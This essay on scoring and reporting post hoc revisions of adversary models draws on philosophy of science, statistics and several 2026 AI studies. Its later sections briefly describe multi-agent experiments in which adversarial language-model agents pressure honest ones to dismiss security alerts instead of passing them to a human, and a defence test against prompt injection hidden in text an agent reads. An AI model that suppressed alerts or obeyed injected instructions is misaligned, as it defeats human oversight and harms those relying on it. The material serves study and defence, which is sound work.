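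The analyst still can't choose the adversary model after seeing the data. Grünwald's guarantee requires the analyst to choose the e-value itself beforehand, which here means fixing the cutoffs, the division of the money and the assumed accuracy. An analyst who preregistered only the cutoff at system 5 has an e-value of 1.59, and can't replace it with 13.6 by deciding now that they would have bet on all thirteen.

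The p-value of 0.033 has a similar weakness if the analyst did not say beforehand that they would revise only the cutoff. In that case, only the original score's p-value (0.073 or 0.121, depending on the baseline) does not depend on guessing what else they might have done.

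## Judging whether a revision is justified

The analyst chose the cutoff at system 7 to fit the twelve outcomes, so the higher score is weak evidence that attackers are stronger. The revision could still be correct, and the analyst may have good reasons for it apart from the score. Philosophers of science have proposed several ways to tell a good revision from an excuse.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to reconcile Newton's mechanics with observations, and the two cases make a good test for these proposals. In 1846 he calculated where a planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its predicted path. Johann Galle looked for it in Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of that position.

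In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning 38 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) faster than Newton's mechanics predicted. He proposed that one or more small bodies between Mercury and the sun were the cause. A country doctor said he had seen one cross in front of the sun, and astronomers called it Vulcan. They watched for it on the dates Le Verrier predicted and during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the whole discrepancy, by then measured at 43 arcseconds, without an extra planet.

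Each repair fitted the orbit that had prompted it, and astronomers learned which planet was real only by searching for both. A revision can be justified when it is made and still turn out to be wrong, as happened with the proposal of Vulcan in 1859.

Even the discovery of Neptune didn't confirm everything Le Verrier had assumed. He had put the planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, but the true figure is 30. Similarly, new breaks might confirm that attackers have gained an ability without confirming the analyst's estimate of their budget.

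### Popper on rescuing a theory

Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would count against it. A theory's supporters can always protect it from a failed prediction by adding an assumption, but if they do so every time, nothing can count against the theory. Popper therefore accepted only additions that make a theory easier to test. The proposals that Neptune and Vulcan existed both meet this standard, but proposing a planet that no instrument could ever detect would not.

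It can be hard to tell which additions are testable, and Popper got a famous case wrong. In 1887 an experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. Two physicists suggested that moving objects shrink by enough to hide the effect. Popper gave this as an example of an untestable addition made to rescue a theory. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that an apparatus with arms of unequal length could test it, and that physicists had already done the experiment in 1932. Popper conceded the point, though he still thought the suggestion less testable than Einstein's theory.

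Widening an adversary model adds predictions that systems will be broken, and Herley pointed out that nothing can refute such a prediction unless it has a deadline. Without deadlines, the widened model is therefore harder to test than the original, and Popper's rule favours the original. With deadlines, each model can be wrong once per system, and the rule favours neither. Even a model whose attacker can break everything is then easy to refute, and the results for six of the twelve systems have already refuted it.

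### Lakatos on revisions that predict something new

Imre Lakatos thought Popper's requirement of testability was too weak. He imagined an astronomer who proposes an unseen planet and, when no telescope finds it, blames a cloud of cosmic dust. When a satellite finds no dust, the astronomer blames a magnetic field. Popper's rule permits each excuse because it is testable, but none of the astronomer's predictions comes true.

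Lakatos argued that one failure is not enough to reject a theory, because every theory faces some results it cannot explain. He concluded that scientists should judge a series of revisions instead of a single version. The series is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if they only explain failures after they happen. For example, proposing an unseen planet to defend Newton's mechanics was progress when it led astronomers to Neptune, but not when they later searched for Vulcan, which they never found.

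Bella and Bistarelli's model of self-interested attackers was progressive in this sense, because it led them to an attack nobody had described. If an analyst shortens the doubling time for AI attackers' capabilities whenever a new AI model exceeds the forecast, but never predicts the next result correctly, the series is degenerating.

Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit. A series of theories that looks hopeless today may succeed next year, so Lakatos's standard never requires anyone to give it up. Lakatos accepted this, and said that scientists may keep working on a degenerating theory as long as they don't deny its poor public record. That rule doesn't help much in choosing between two adversary models, but it is a good reason to keep reporting the original score.

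### Worrall on evidence used to build a theory

Mercury's orbit was also a problem for Lakatos. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for over fifty years when Einstein explained it, so it was not a new fact, yet physicists counted it as strong evidence for relativity. John Worrall, developing an idea of Elie Zahar's, argued that what matters is whether the scientist needed the evidence to build the theory, not when the evidence was discovered. Le Verrier had chosen Vulcan's mass and orbit to produce the 38 arcseconds, whereas Einstein's theory contained nothing he could adjust to produce 43.

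Worrall considers theories that leave a number unspecified. The wave theory of light, for example, does not give the wavelength of a particular lamp's light. A physicist can work it out from the spacing of the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. With that wavelength filled in, the theory is certain to agree with the spacing whether or not light is a wave, so the agreement is no evidence that light is a wave. The spacing is evidence for the wavelength, but only for somebody who already accepts the wave theory. If the theory, using the same wavelength, correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, it gains support.

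The breaks of systems 6 and 7 were used to set the cutoff, as the two-slit result is used to set the wavelength in the wave theory of light. If attackers differ only in strength, so that a cutoff is the right kind of model, the two breaks are a good reason to put the cutoff at 7. They don't support the assumption that attackers differ only in strength, and the survival of system 5 is a reason to doubt it.

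One objection is that this makes evidence depend on the analyst's personal history. Suppose a second analyst had set the cutoff at 7 from the start, after studying the price of computing power. The twelve outcomes would then support the second analyst's model more than the first's, although the models are identical. Worrall can reply that the difference lies in the reasons for the cutoff, which anyone can inspect. The first analyst could also gain a reason that does not depend on the misses by studying the price of computing power.

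### Hitchcock and Sober on overfitting

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a statistical reason to care how someone built a model. Any set of outcomes mixes a lasting pattern with accidents. A modeller who has seen all the outcomes can fit the accidents too, which statisticians call overfitting, and the model then does worse on new cases. Nobody can fit the accidents in outcomes they haven't seen, so a successful prediction is evidence that the modeller did not overfit.

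For example, suppose attackers break every system up to a certain strength, except that one outcome in ten is reversed by chance, and system 5 was one of those exceptions. The analyst notices which company made system 5 and adds a rule that that company's systems withstand attack. The rule corrects the error on system 5, but if it reverses the prediction for a fifth of all new systems, it will be right about only 10% of those, where the simpler model would have been right about 90%. Accuracy on all new systems then falls from 90% to 74% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%).

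Moving the cutoff from 5 to 7 carries less risk of overfitting, because the model still has only one adjustable number. Hitchcock and Sober accept that when readers can see how a model was built, they can check for overfitting directly, and it then matters much less whether the model came before or after the data. Their argument also assumes that the pattern will last. Attackers learn, so even a model that doesn't overfit can fail on next year's systems.

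### Mayo on severe tests

Under Deborah Mayo's more general standard, a claim has passed a severe test if the method would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) gives cases where the same data can suggest a claim and test it severely. In one case, Mayo searched for a car whose tail fin matched a dent in her Camaro. She used the dent to form the hypothesis, but the match was still strong evidence because almost no other kind of car could have left that shape.

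Mayo also gives the example of searching a database for a match with a criminal's DNA. She assumes that false matches are extremely rare, and the argument depends heavily on how rare they are. If a test produces one false match per billion comparisons, a search of a million innocent people has about a 0.1% chance of producing any. At one per million, the chance is 63%.

A missed break can itself be evidence for a revision. Suppose the logs of system 6 contain traces that only somebody with the excluded ability could have left. Although the analyst learned of the ability from the miss, the miss is also severe evidence that at least one attacker has it. This is an exception to Worrall's rule, at least if one applies the rule mechanically. But the logs do not show that the ability is common, or that the cutoff should be 7 instead of 8.

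### Whether preregistration makes a test's severity clearer

A recent dispute concerns analysts who depart from their written plans. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that a departure can make a test less or more severe, and can also make its conclusion more valid. Lakens discusses five reasons for departing: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violated assumptions and false background hypotheses.

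An analyst of adversary models could meet all five of these problems: a company withdraws a system before the deadline, the plan lists one system twice, nobody has decided how to score the theft of half a key, two systems turn out to share their code, or a description overlooks how the processor behaves. Removing a duplicate system makes the test more severe because one lucky guess no longer counts twice, while moving the cutoff to fit the misses makes it less severe.

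In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) raises two objections to this defence of preregistration. One is that Popper and Mayo mean different things by severity. Popper measured it by dividing the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true by the probability of the result on background knowledge alone. If the revised model is right 90% of the time and background knowledge gives each outcome a 50% chance, the calculation is the same as for the earlier bet, and each correct prediction multiplies the score by 1.8. The revised model scores about 129 whether the analyst chose the cutoff before or after the outcomes, so a record of what the analyst planned doesn't change the score.

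Rubin is right about the formula, but it is a poor guide for a forecaster. An analyst who copied out the twelve outcomes and called them predictions would score 1.8¹², or about 1,157, which exceeds every cutoff. Popper also required a test to be a sincere attempt to refute the theory. As Rubin explains it, the result must be improbable given background knowledge, and an accepted rival theory must predict something else. Other scientists judge in open discussion whether a test meets this requirement. They would presumably reject the copied list, but the formula would not help them do so.

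Rubin's other objection is stronger and applies to Mayo's kind of severity, which depends on how often a procedure would go wrong over many repetitions. Applying Gelman and Loken's argument to plans that allow departures, Rubin argues that other data would have called for other departures, and that each adds another possible test. Three independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 14% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95³), but nobody can do this calculation for an unknown number of tests. The severity is then as unclear as it would have been without a plan, even if the researcher made no departures this time but would have made some with other data.

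Preregistered studies often depart from their plans. Rubin cites reviews in five fields in which, on average, about three quarters of studies did so. In two reviews of psychology, the figures were 59% and 93%.

Mayo returned to the subject in August 2026 and sided with Lakens, without mentioning Rubin. She argues that preregistration has a logical purpose, since choosing among results can raise the probability of error, and a social one, since it lets other people check what the researcher chose. The social argument answers part of Rubin's objection, because readers who can see a departure from the plan can criticise it even if they cannot quantify its effect.

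Much of the problem is avoidable for adversary models. An analyst can write down beforehand which revisions are allowed. For example, if only the cutoff may move, a worthless ranking has a 0.033 probability of scoring 11 or more. The analyst can also commit to reporting the score of the original predictions whatever happens. That part of the procedure is then fixed, and Rubin accepts that fixed procedures make severity clearer. Rubin doubts that scientists can often be confident enough to fix a procedure, but comparing a list of predictions with a list of breaks requires fewer assumptions than most psychology experiments.

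### Four questions about the twelve systems

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any revision. Is there evidence for it apart from the wrong prediction? Does it apply to every case? Which new errors does it make? What does it predict that the original model did not?

Suppose the original model assumed attackers had enough money for 300 hours of computing. Breaking system 5 takes 200 hours, system 7 takes 1,000 and system 8 takes 50,000. The analyst then learns that the price of computing has fallen to a seventh of what it was, so the same money buys 2,100 hours. This price change is evidence from outside the twelve cases, and it lets the analyst calculate the new budget. The wrong predictions alone could not determine that number, because they fit a budget of 40,000 hours equally well.

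Cheaper computing is available to all attackers, so the analyst has to apply the new budget to all twelve systems. The change corrects the predictions for systems 6 and 7 and causes no new errors. The revised model also predicts that a new system requiring 1,500 hours will break, whereas the original model predicted that it would hold. Raising the budget is well supported here. If the analyst's only evidence were the two misses, it would still be worth trying, but mainly to suggest what to test next.

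Narrowing the model to correct the prediction for system 5 is much harder to justify. Cutting the attackers' budget to 150 hours would explain why the system held, but nothing else suggests that their budget is so small, and the breaks at systems 6 and 7 rule it out.

A better way to narrow the model might be to assume that attackers ignore systems that protect little of value, and that system 5 is one of these. Stolen messages in which attackers rank their targets by value would be independent evidence for this. But suppose systems 2 and 3 protect just as little, and attackers broke both. Applied consistently, the revised model gets system 5 right but systems 2 and 3 wrong, so it scores 8, compared with the original 9. An analyst could avoid the lower score by exempting only system 5, but that would be an exception made for a single case.

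The analyst could also leave the false alarm unexplained for now and pay a skilled team to attack system 5 for 300 hours. If the team breaks it, the model was probably right about what attackers can do and wrong about whether they would try. If the team fails, the most likely source of the error is the description of the system.

### Testing both models on new systems

New systems can provide evidence that the original twelve cannot, as long as the analyst finalizes the revised model before seeing the new systems' outcomes. The Center for Open Science, which runs a public registry of research plans, recommends keeping the original registration, linking the new one to it, and stating what changed and why. In *Multi-Stage Registration*, Goos proposes making such updates a normal part of registration. Readers can then see which model made each prediction.

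The sign test is a fair comparison on these systems. It still counts only the systems on which the two models disagree. With cutoffs at 5 and 7, those are the systems whose strength falls between the old cutoff and the new one. Five correct predictions out of five would give a p-value below 0.05, and so would seven out of eight (9/256, or 0.035).

| Systems on which the models disagree | Correct predictions needed | p-value | Chance of passing if the revised model is right 90% of the time | Chance if it is right 75% of the time |
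|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 59% | 24% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.035 | 81% | 37% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 99% | 62% |

A small test will therefore often fail to recognise a better model. The models disagreed about two of the original twelve systems, and at that rate the analyst would need about 30 new systems to find five disagreements and 48 to find eight. Picking systems from the range where the models disagree is quicker. This is fair as long as the analyst picks them without knowing the outcomes, but the scores won't measure accuracy on ordinary systems.

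The analyst also has to fix the number of disagreements in advance. An analyst who plans to stop after five if all five go well, and otherwise to continue to eight, has two chances to succeed. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight results, 13 pass at either five or eight, so the real probability of a false success is 13/256, or 0.051.

When a revision widens the model, the wider model predicts "broken" and the original predicts "holds" for every disputed system, so comparing them only counts how many of those systems break. The wider model looks better the longer the analyst waits, which is another reason to set a deadline. A model in which attackers can break everything would score just as well on these systems. To show that the cutoff belongs at 7 and not higher, the analyst needs systems just above 7 that hold.

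### Predictions that attackers can read

Publishing a prediction can change its outcome. If the analyst announces that system 9 will hold, attackers may take that as a challenge or go elsewhere. If the analyst announces that system 6 will break, its owners may repair it. A prediction that fails for such a reason may be weak evidence about whether the adversary model was right when the prediction was made.

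An analyst can commit to predictions without revealing them by saving them in a file and publishing its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so when the analyst releases the file after the deadline, anyone can confirm that it hasn't been altered. The file should also include a long random number. There are only 4,096 possible lists of yes-or-no predictions for twelve systems, so without the random number an attacker could hash them all and see which one matches.

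A dishonest analyst could still seal thirteen files, one for each cutoff, and open only the best. Preventing this requires a public register of everything the analyst has sealed. It is also hard to justify keeping a prediction secret when the owners of a weak system could have used the warning. The analyst can warn them privately and record which version of the system the prediction covers, so that the repaired version counts as a different case.

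### A tolerance that was too loose

A prediction of a quantity needs a tolerance as well as a date, to settle how close the result must be for the prediction to count as correct. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) sealed forecasts of how groups of AI agents would respond to an attack. Each group contained twelve copies of a small language model, which repeatedly decided whether to dismiss a security alert or pass it to a human. The instructions rewarded agents for matching a partner's choice, and each agent remembered its last five encounters. The attack replaced some of the agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

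Magistrali and Shani first observed groups without adversaries and measured how an honest agent's choice depended on the number of dismissals it remembered. They then calculated how often honest agents would see a dismissal during an attack. If there are *k* adversaries and honest agents dismiss at rate *m*, the share of dismissals is roughly (*k* + (12 − *k*)*m*)/12. Honest agents dismiss more often when they remember more dismissals, which changes the share again. The forecast is the value of *m* at which this process settles.

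| Adversaries | Forecast rate of dismissal | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The sealed forecasts passed if at least two of the three were within 5 percentage points. All three were within 0.8 points, which is impressive, but passing the test did not establish that accuracy. Magistrali and Shani point out that someone who answered 65% every time would also have passed. The average error is better evidence, at 0.6 points for the sealed forecasts compared with 2.9 for the constant answer.

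In another test, the same tolerance passed a poor forecast. The instructions now included a rule against dismissing the alert while a required record was missing, and six adversaries argued for dismissing it anyway. The forecast was that honest agents would dismiss it about 1% of the time, but they did so 4.9% of the time. The actual rate was about five times the forecast, yet the forecast passed because the difference was only 3.9 points. A forecast of 0% would also have passed.

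For twelve later comparisons, including groups of 24 and 48 agents, Magistrali and Shani also sealed ranges that should have contained the average result 95% of the time. All twelve forecasts came within 5 points of the results, but eight results fell below their ranges, when fewer than one should have fallen outside. The ranges were a narrower standard than the 5-point tolerance, and they showed that the forecasts tended to be too high. An analyst could avoid this problem by setting the tolerance from the forecast's expected error and naming a simple alternative forecast that it has to beat.

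Magistrali and Shani also revised their model. The original formula allowed an agent to be its own partner, which is impossible. Correcting this after the first three results reduced the average error from 0.58 to 0.45 points, although only one of the three forecasts improved. They labelled the correction retrospective and used the corrected formula for the later forecasts. In the new runs with twelve agents and four adversaries, honest agents dismissed 63.3% of the time. The corrected formula had predicted 66.3%, and the original would have been slightly closer at 65.4%. The correction was still justified, because the reason for it did not depend on the score. Some other assumption is probably making the forecasts too high.

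The sealed files were in the project's own archive, and Magistrali and Shani do not claim to have registered them elsewhere, so outsiders have to trust the dates.

### Nine predictions about AI-enabled terrorism

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, was published on 15 October 2026, so its predictions have a public date. It ends with nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur, and describes them as falsifiable. Whether anyone can score them depends on the definitions, the deadline and the number of cases.

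The definition of a major event is fairly clear. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Deciding whether AI enabled the attack will be harder. A scorer would need to know, for example, whether an attack counts as AI-enabled if the attacker asked a chatbot a few questions they could have answered at a library.

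Casper also thinks two things can be predicted. One is that the harm will probably be biological, chemical or cyber. This cannot be wrong if only those three kinds of attack count as the event. The other is that the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a closed model with poor safeguards. Only an attack using a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this prediction, and after such an attack many people would conclude that the model's safeguards had been poor. Listing now which models count as well safeguarded would prevent this.

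A prediction that something will "probably" happen is also hard to judge, because one event cannot refute it. Stating a probability, such as 80%, would at least let a scorer penalise confident mistakes more than cautious ones. But the first attack is a single case, so nine correct predictions about it may reflect one good guess about the attacker. Similarly, one guess can produce several correct answers when some of the twelve systems are near-copies.

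Unlike a prediction of a break, a prediction about how an attack will happen doesn't need a deadline, but nobody can score it until the attack happens. Casper's statement that something will eventually happen has no deadline, so no period without an attack could refute it. He is more specific about open-weight models, which he says might match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. That prediction would be easy to check with a named test and a required score.

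Casper hopes the paper will help prevent an attack. If developers respond by improving their safeguards, the first attack may come later or take a different form, and some of the predictions may fail because people believed them. To allow for this, a scorer would need a record of the safeguards in place in October 2026 and those developers added afterwards.

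## Reporting the original and the revised score

The analyst now has two scores for the same twelve systems, 9 from the original model and 11 from the revised one. Readers need both scores and enough detail to see how the analyst got from one to the other.

### A model report

The dates in this report are invented, like the rest of the example. The analyst registered the coin-toss baseline together with the predictions.

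| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original score | 9 of 12, from a cutoff after system 5 registered on 12 January 2026; outcomes as of 30 June 2026 |
| Original p-value | 0.073 |
| Revised score (post hoc) | 11 of 12, from a cutoff after system 7 chosen on 14 July 2026 |
| Naive p-value | 0.0032, not valid because the analyst had seen the outcomes |
| Corrected p-value | 0.021 to 0.073, depending on which other revisions were open; 0.033 if any cutoff was |
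| Reason for the change | Computing costs a seventh of the price the original model assumed, so attackers can afford 2,100 hours instead of 300 |
| Predictions changed | Systems 6 and 7, from "holds" to "broken" |
| Alternatives tried | Cutoffs after systems 4, 6 and 8 (10 of 12 each); attackers ignore low-value systems (8 of 12) |
| New cases | No outcomes yet; predictions from both models for eight new systems registered on 1 August 2026 |

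In prose, the same report might read:

The model registered on 12 January 2026 correctly predicted 9 of 12 outcomes (p = 0.073). After seeing the outcomes, the analyst found that computing had become much cheaper and raised the attacker's budget from 300 to 2,100 hours. The revised model scores 11 of 12 on the same systems, but this score is post hoc. The usual calculation would give p = 0.0032, but allowing for other revisions the analyst might have made puts the p-value between 0.021 and 0.073. The revision changed only the predictions for systems 6 and 7, and system 5 is still a false alarm. Four alternatives scored 10, 10, 10 and 8. The revised model will be tested on eight new systems, none of which has an outcome yet.

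### What readers would get wrong without each item

Without the original score, a reader would mistake 11 of 12 for the analyst's forecasting record and expect the next predictions to be right about 92% of the time. Without the date of the predictions, they could not tell a forecast from a description written afterwards. Without the date of the outcomes, they might think system 8 is permanently safe, when all we know is that nobody had broken it by 30 June. Without the original p-value, they might find 75% impressive, although tossing coins would do at least as well 7.3% of the time.

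Without the words "post hoc", a reader would treat the revised score as a second successful forecast. The naive p-value is wrong but worth printing, because anyone can calculate it from a score of 11 out of 12, and a reader who did so might think the analyst had mistakenly understated the evidence. Printing it beside the corrected range also shows how much of the apparent strength came from choosing the cutoff late. A single corrected figure would be slightly misleading, because it would suggest that somebody knows what else the analyst would have tried.

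A reader who did not know the reason for the change would think the analyst picked system 7 only because it scored best. They would also not know what budget to assume for new systems, because the twelve outcomes alone are not enough to determine it. The analyst looked up the price of computing only after seeing the misses. The price is independent evidence for the new budget, but the p-value still needs correcting because an analyst whose first model had scored 11 might never have checked the price.

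A rise in the score from 9 to 11 could come from two corrected predictions, or from three corrected predictions and one new error. Without the list of changed predictions, a reader might think the revision had also corrected the false alarm at system 5.

Without a list of the alternatives, a reader would assume that the analyst tried one revision and it worked. The list also lets readers check the correction. The count of thirteen cutoffs does not include the rule that attackers ignore low-value systems. Adding that rule, with the cutoff left at 5, raises the number of outcome patterns that allow a score of 11 or more from 134 to 142, and the p-value from 0.033 to 0.035. The effect is small because most of those patterns already fit some cutoff. Several alternatives with very different predictions would have had a larger effect.

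New cases need a separate entry so that nobody pools them with the old ones. Suppose the revised model later gets six of eight new systems right. That result alone has a p-value of 0.14 (37/256), which is weak evidence. Pooling the new systems with the original twelve gives 17 of 20 and an apparent p-value of 0.0013, but eleven of the 17 successes come from systems whose outcomes the analyst already knew.

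### Guidance on departures from a plan

*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) gives psychologists a table for reporting changes of this kind. Each departure from a registered plan has its own row, where researchers classify the change, say why and when they made it, quote the original wording, describe what they did instead, and judge how the change affects the findings. A separate part of the table is for decisions that the plan left open, such as how to score the theft of half a key.

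The entry for timing has five options, from before data collection to after the results are known, because the risk of bias grows as researchers learn more. The change of cutoff belongs under the last option. Willroth and Atherton advise researchers who make changes at that stage to leave the registration as it is and explain the change in the paper. They also recommend reporting the results of the planned analysis alongside the new ones whenever possible.

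The researchers' table has no column for the alternatives they tried or for a corrected p-value, so an analyst revising an adversary model should add both.

Disclosing a change probably does an author little harm. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how a departure from the plan would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average rating was 3.3 if the authors disclosed the departure and 1.3 if it emerged during peer review. The editors were judging an imaginary paper, and only a fifth of those invited are in the results, so real decisions could be harsher. Many authors still don't disclose their changes. In one review that Willroth and Atherton cite, nine of the 25 studies that departed from their plans disclosed none of the departures.

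### Local and global significance

Particle physicists routinely publish two significance figures for the same signal. They look for a new particle as a bump in the number of collisions at some mass, often without knowing the mass in advance. The local significance reflects how likely such a bump is to appear by chance at the exact mass where it was seen, and the global significance reflects how likely one is to appear by chance anywhere in the range they searched. For the twelve systems, the naive p-value of 0.0032 corresponds to the local figure, and the p-value of 0.033, which allows for every cutoff, corresponds to the global one.

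In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, announced an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass of about 750 GeV. In its published analysis, ATLAS reported a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations and a global significance of 2.1, which allows for the many places an excess could have appeared by chance. That correction raised the p-value about 370-fold, from about 0.00005 to 0.018. Physicists normally claim a discovery only at five standard deviations. By August 2016 both experiments had several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared.

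Even a global significance covers only the search that the physicists define. ATLAS and CMS run hundreds of searches, and some will show a bump of two standard deviations by chance. The 750 GeV signal attracted more interest than such a bump would because CMS had a smaller excess at about the same mass, and a chance bump in one experiment doesn't make a bump at the same mass in the other more likely. An analyst who reports a corrected p-value should likewise say which revisions the correction covers.

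### How AI papers reported their changes in 2026

Several AI papers from 2026 had to report a result that changed after registration. Most changes were to how the researchers scored outcomes, not to an adversary model, but the researchers faced the same choice of whether to keep or replace the first result.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, studied what a language model should do when a document contradicts what it learned in training. In one test they gave models 10,942 questions, 89% of them with an altered document. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. After reading the scores, they found that their registered scoring program kept only the first item of any answer written as a list. Answers from the "plain reader", a simple comparison method, often listed a drug before the dosage that the question asked for, so the program dropped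 the dosage. The plain reader scored −70.2 with the registered program and −40.2 with one that read the whole answer. Pham and Tran report both scores and label the second post hoc.

The correction weakened the researchers' case. Their method scored about −29 with either program, but its lead over the plain reader shrank from 41 points to 11, and they use the smaller lead in their main results. A post hoc change is easier to trust when it hurts the researcher's claim, but readers need both scores to tell whether it did.

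Pham and Tran had also replaced part of their method. Under the corrected program, the version they first registered scored −37.7, only 2.5 points better than the plain reader. They added the new version in an amendment later the same day, before anybody had read an answer or a score from this test, so its score is not post hoc in the way the analyst's 11 is. They kept the first version in the results, which lets readers see that most of the 11-point lead depends on the amendment.

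A rule written in advance can settle which score is the main result. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where a robot should store its experience, used a simulator that reset the scene after 24 seconds without the control program detecting it. The registered plan makes the success rate as originally run the main result, and a figure that allows for the resets appears beside it but never replaces it. Readers also need to know when researchers drop part of a plan. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, says that one planned robot study did not take place and that the related result comes from mathematical analysis alone.

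Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, instead replaced the old scores throughout. The paper tests how well language models keep track of a long list of records. The original program gave each line of output a single error label, so a mistake in counting could hide a mistake in arithmetic on the same line. After outside reviewers pointed this out, Serval scored every kind of error separately and moved the old values to an appendix, marked as replaced. The p-value for one comparison rose from 0.0002 to 0.71. The main test of whether models get worse at recognising repeated records did not change.

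Replacing a score is reasonable when the old one was a measurement error that anybody can confirm from the logs. That reason doesn't apply to the analyst's original score of 9 of 12, which accurately records how the predictions turned out. If somebody had wrongly recorded system 5 as having held, Serval's approach would be right. The analyst would correct the outcome, rescore both models (10 for the original and 12 for the revised one) and note the old entry in an appendix.

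Serval's treatment of multiple tests is also a good model for a corrected range. Of 24 p-values, 15 were below the threshold of 0.01 before correction. Correcting for all the tests as one group left seven below it, and correcting for each claim's tests as a separate group left eleven. Serval reports both results but relies on the first, because the idea of grouping by claim came after the first correction had been calculated.

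Two other papers made disclosures and also collected more data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether an adversary that gradually increases its interference does more harm than one that keeps it constant at the same average level. The main experiment used a different AI agent and a different measure of success from the registered ones, so the researchers reran it as registered and put those results in the main text. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) discloses two choices its researchers made after looking at a pilot of 316 runs, dates both, and recalculates every main result on data collected afterward. The eight new systems in the model report serve the same purpose.

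In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with AI models or with only the internet. On the registered main measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (p = 0.76). A post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks was more favorable to the AI group. It estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

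A report should give both the main result and the post hoc estimate, because readers could misread either one alone. The main result does not show that the AI models were no help at all, because so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a large effect. The post hoc estimate is a 40% improvement, but its interval also includes zero effect and some harm. Anyone whose adversary model says that AI turns novices into capable attackers should count this as a failed prediction for mid-2025 models. The pooled estimate is a reason to run a larger trial on individual tasks.

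### Reporting the score at every attacker strength

The analyst can also report the score for every possible cutoff, so that nobody has to rely on the analyst's choice of one:

| Cutoff after system | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed breaks | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
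| Score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Readers who think attackers are stronger or weaker than the analyst assumes can look up the score under their own assumption. They can also see that the best cutoff scores just one point more than the next best. If system 7 had held, the cutoffs after systems 4 and 6 would have scored 11, and the cutoff after system 7 would have scored 10.

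The analyst could also test the ranking without a cutoff. Pairing each system that broke with each one that held gives 36 pairs. The analyst had ranked the broken system as weaker in 34 of them, all except system 5 paired with systems 6 and 7. If the six breaks had fallen at random in the ranking, only 4 of the 924 possible arrangements would do at least as well, which gives a p-value of 0.0043. If the analyst had registered this test together with the ranking, that would be stronger evidence than any valid p-value in the model report, but choosing the test now would be another post hoc decision. The test also measures only the ranking, so it can't help decide where the cutoff belongs.

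GAUGE, which Gupta and Rana proposed in September 2026, applies a similar idea to cryptography. They measure, in powers of two, the time, memory and other resources that each known attack on a cipher uses. Each resource is given a weight, and the cipher's security under those weights is the lowest weighted resource use of any known attack. Gupta and Rana report this value for a range of weights and call the result a security profile.

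If time has a weight of 1 and memory a weight of *m*, the security of ML-KEM-768 is 186 + 132.18*m* bits. AES-192 stays at 192 bits whatever the weight, because searching for its key takes hardly any memory. ML-KEM-768 is therefore 6 bits weaker than AES-192 if memory has no weight and 126 bits stronger if memory counts as much as time. NIST includes memory in its comparisons, but the French and German security agencies do not. Gupta and Rana prove that when two profiles cross like this, no single rating can faithfully reflect the resources required, rank every comparable pair of ciphers and stay the same under every way of weighting those resources.

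They include only cost models that somebody has defended in published work, so that absurd attackers don't widen the range. An analyst could likewise highlight only the cutoffs that somebody has given evidence for. In the example, the fall in the price of computing supports the cutoff after system 7, but nothing supports assuming an attacker who can break all twelve systems.

Researchers can vary the definition of a successful attack as well as the attacker. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The defence turns the text into an image before the agent reads it. Under the strict definition, an attack succeeds only if it produces exactly the outcome the attacker wanted. The relaxed definition also counts harmful actions that the agent attempted but got partly wrong. Switching to the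 relaxed definition raised success rates by at most 5.4 percentage points for plain text and 6.2 for images. The defence still reduced successful attacks on every model that had been vulnerable, so the conclusion held under both definitions. These results are for fixed attacks, and the paper separately reports results for attacks that adapt to the defence.

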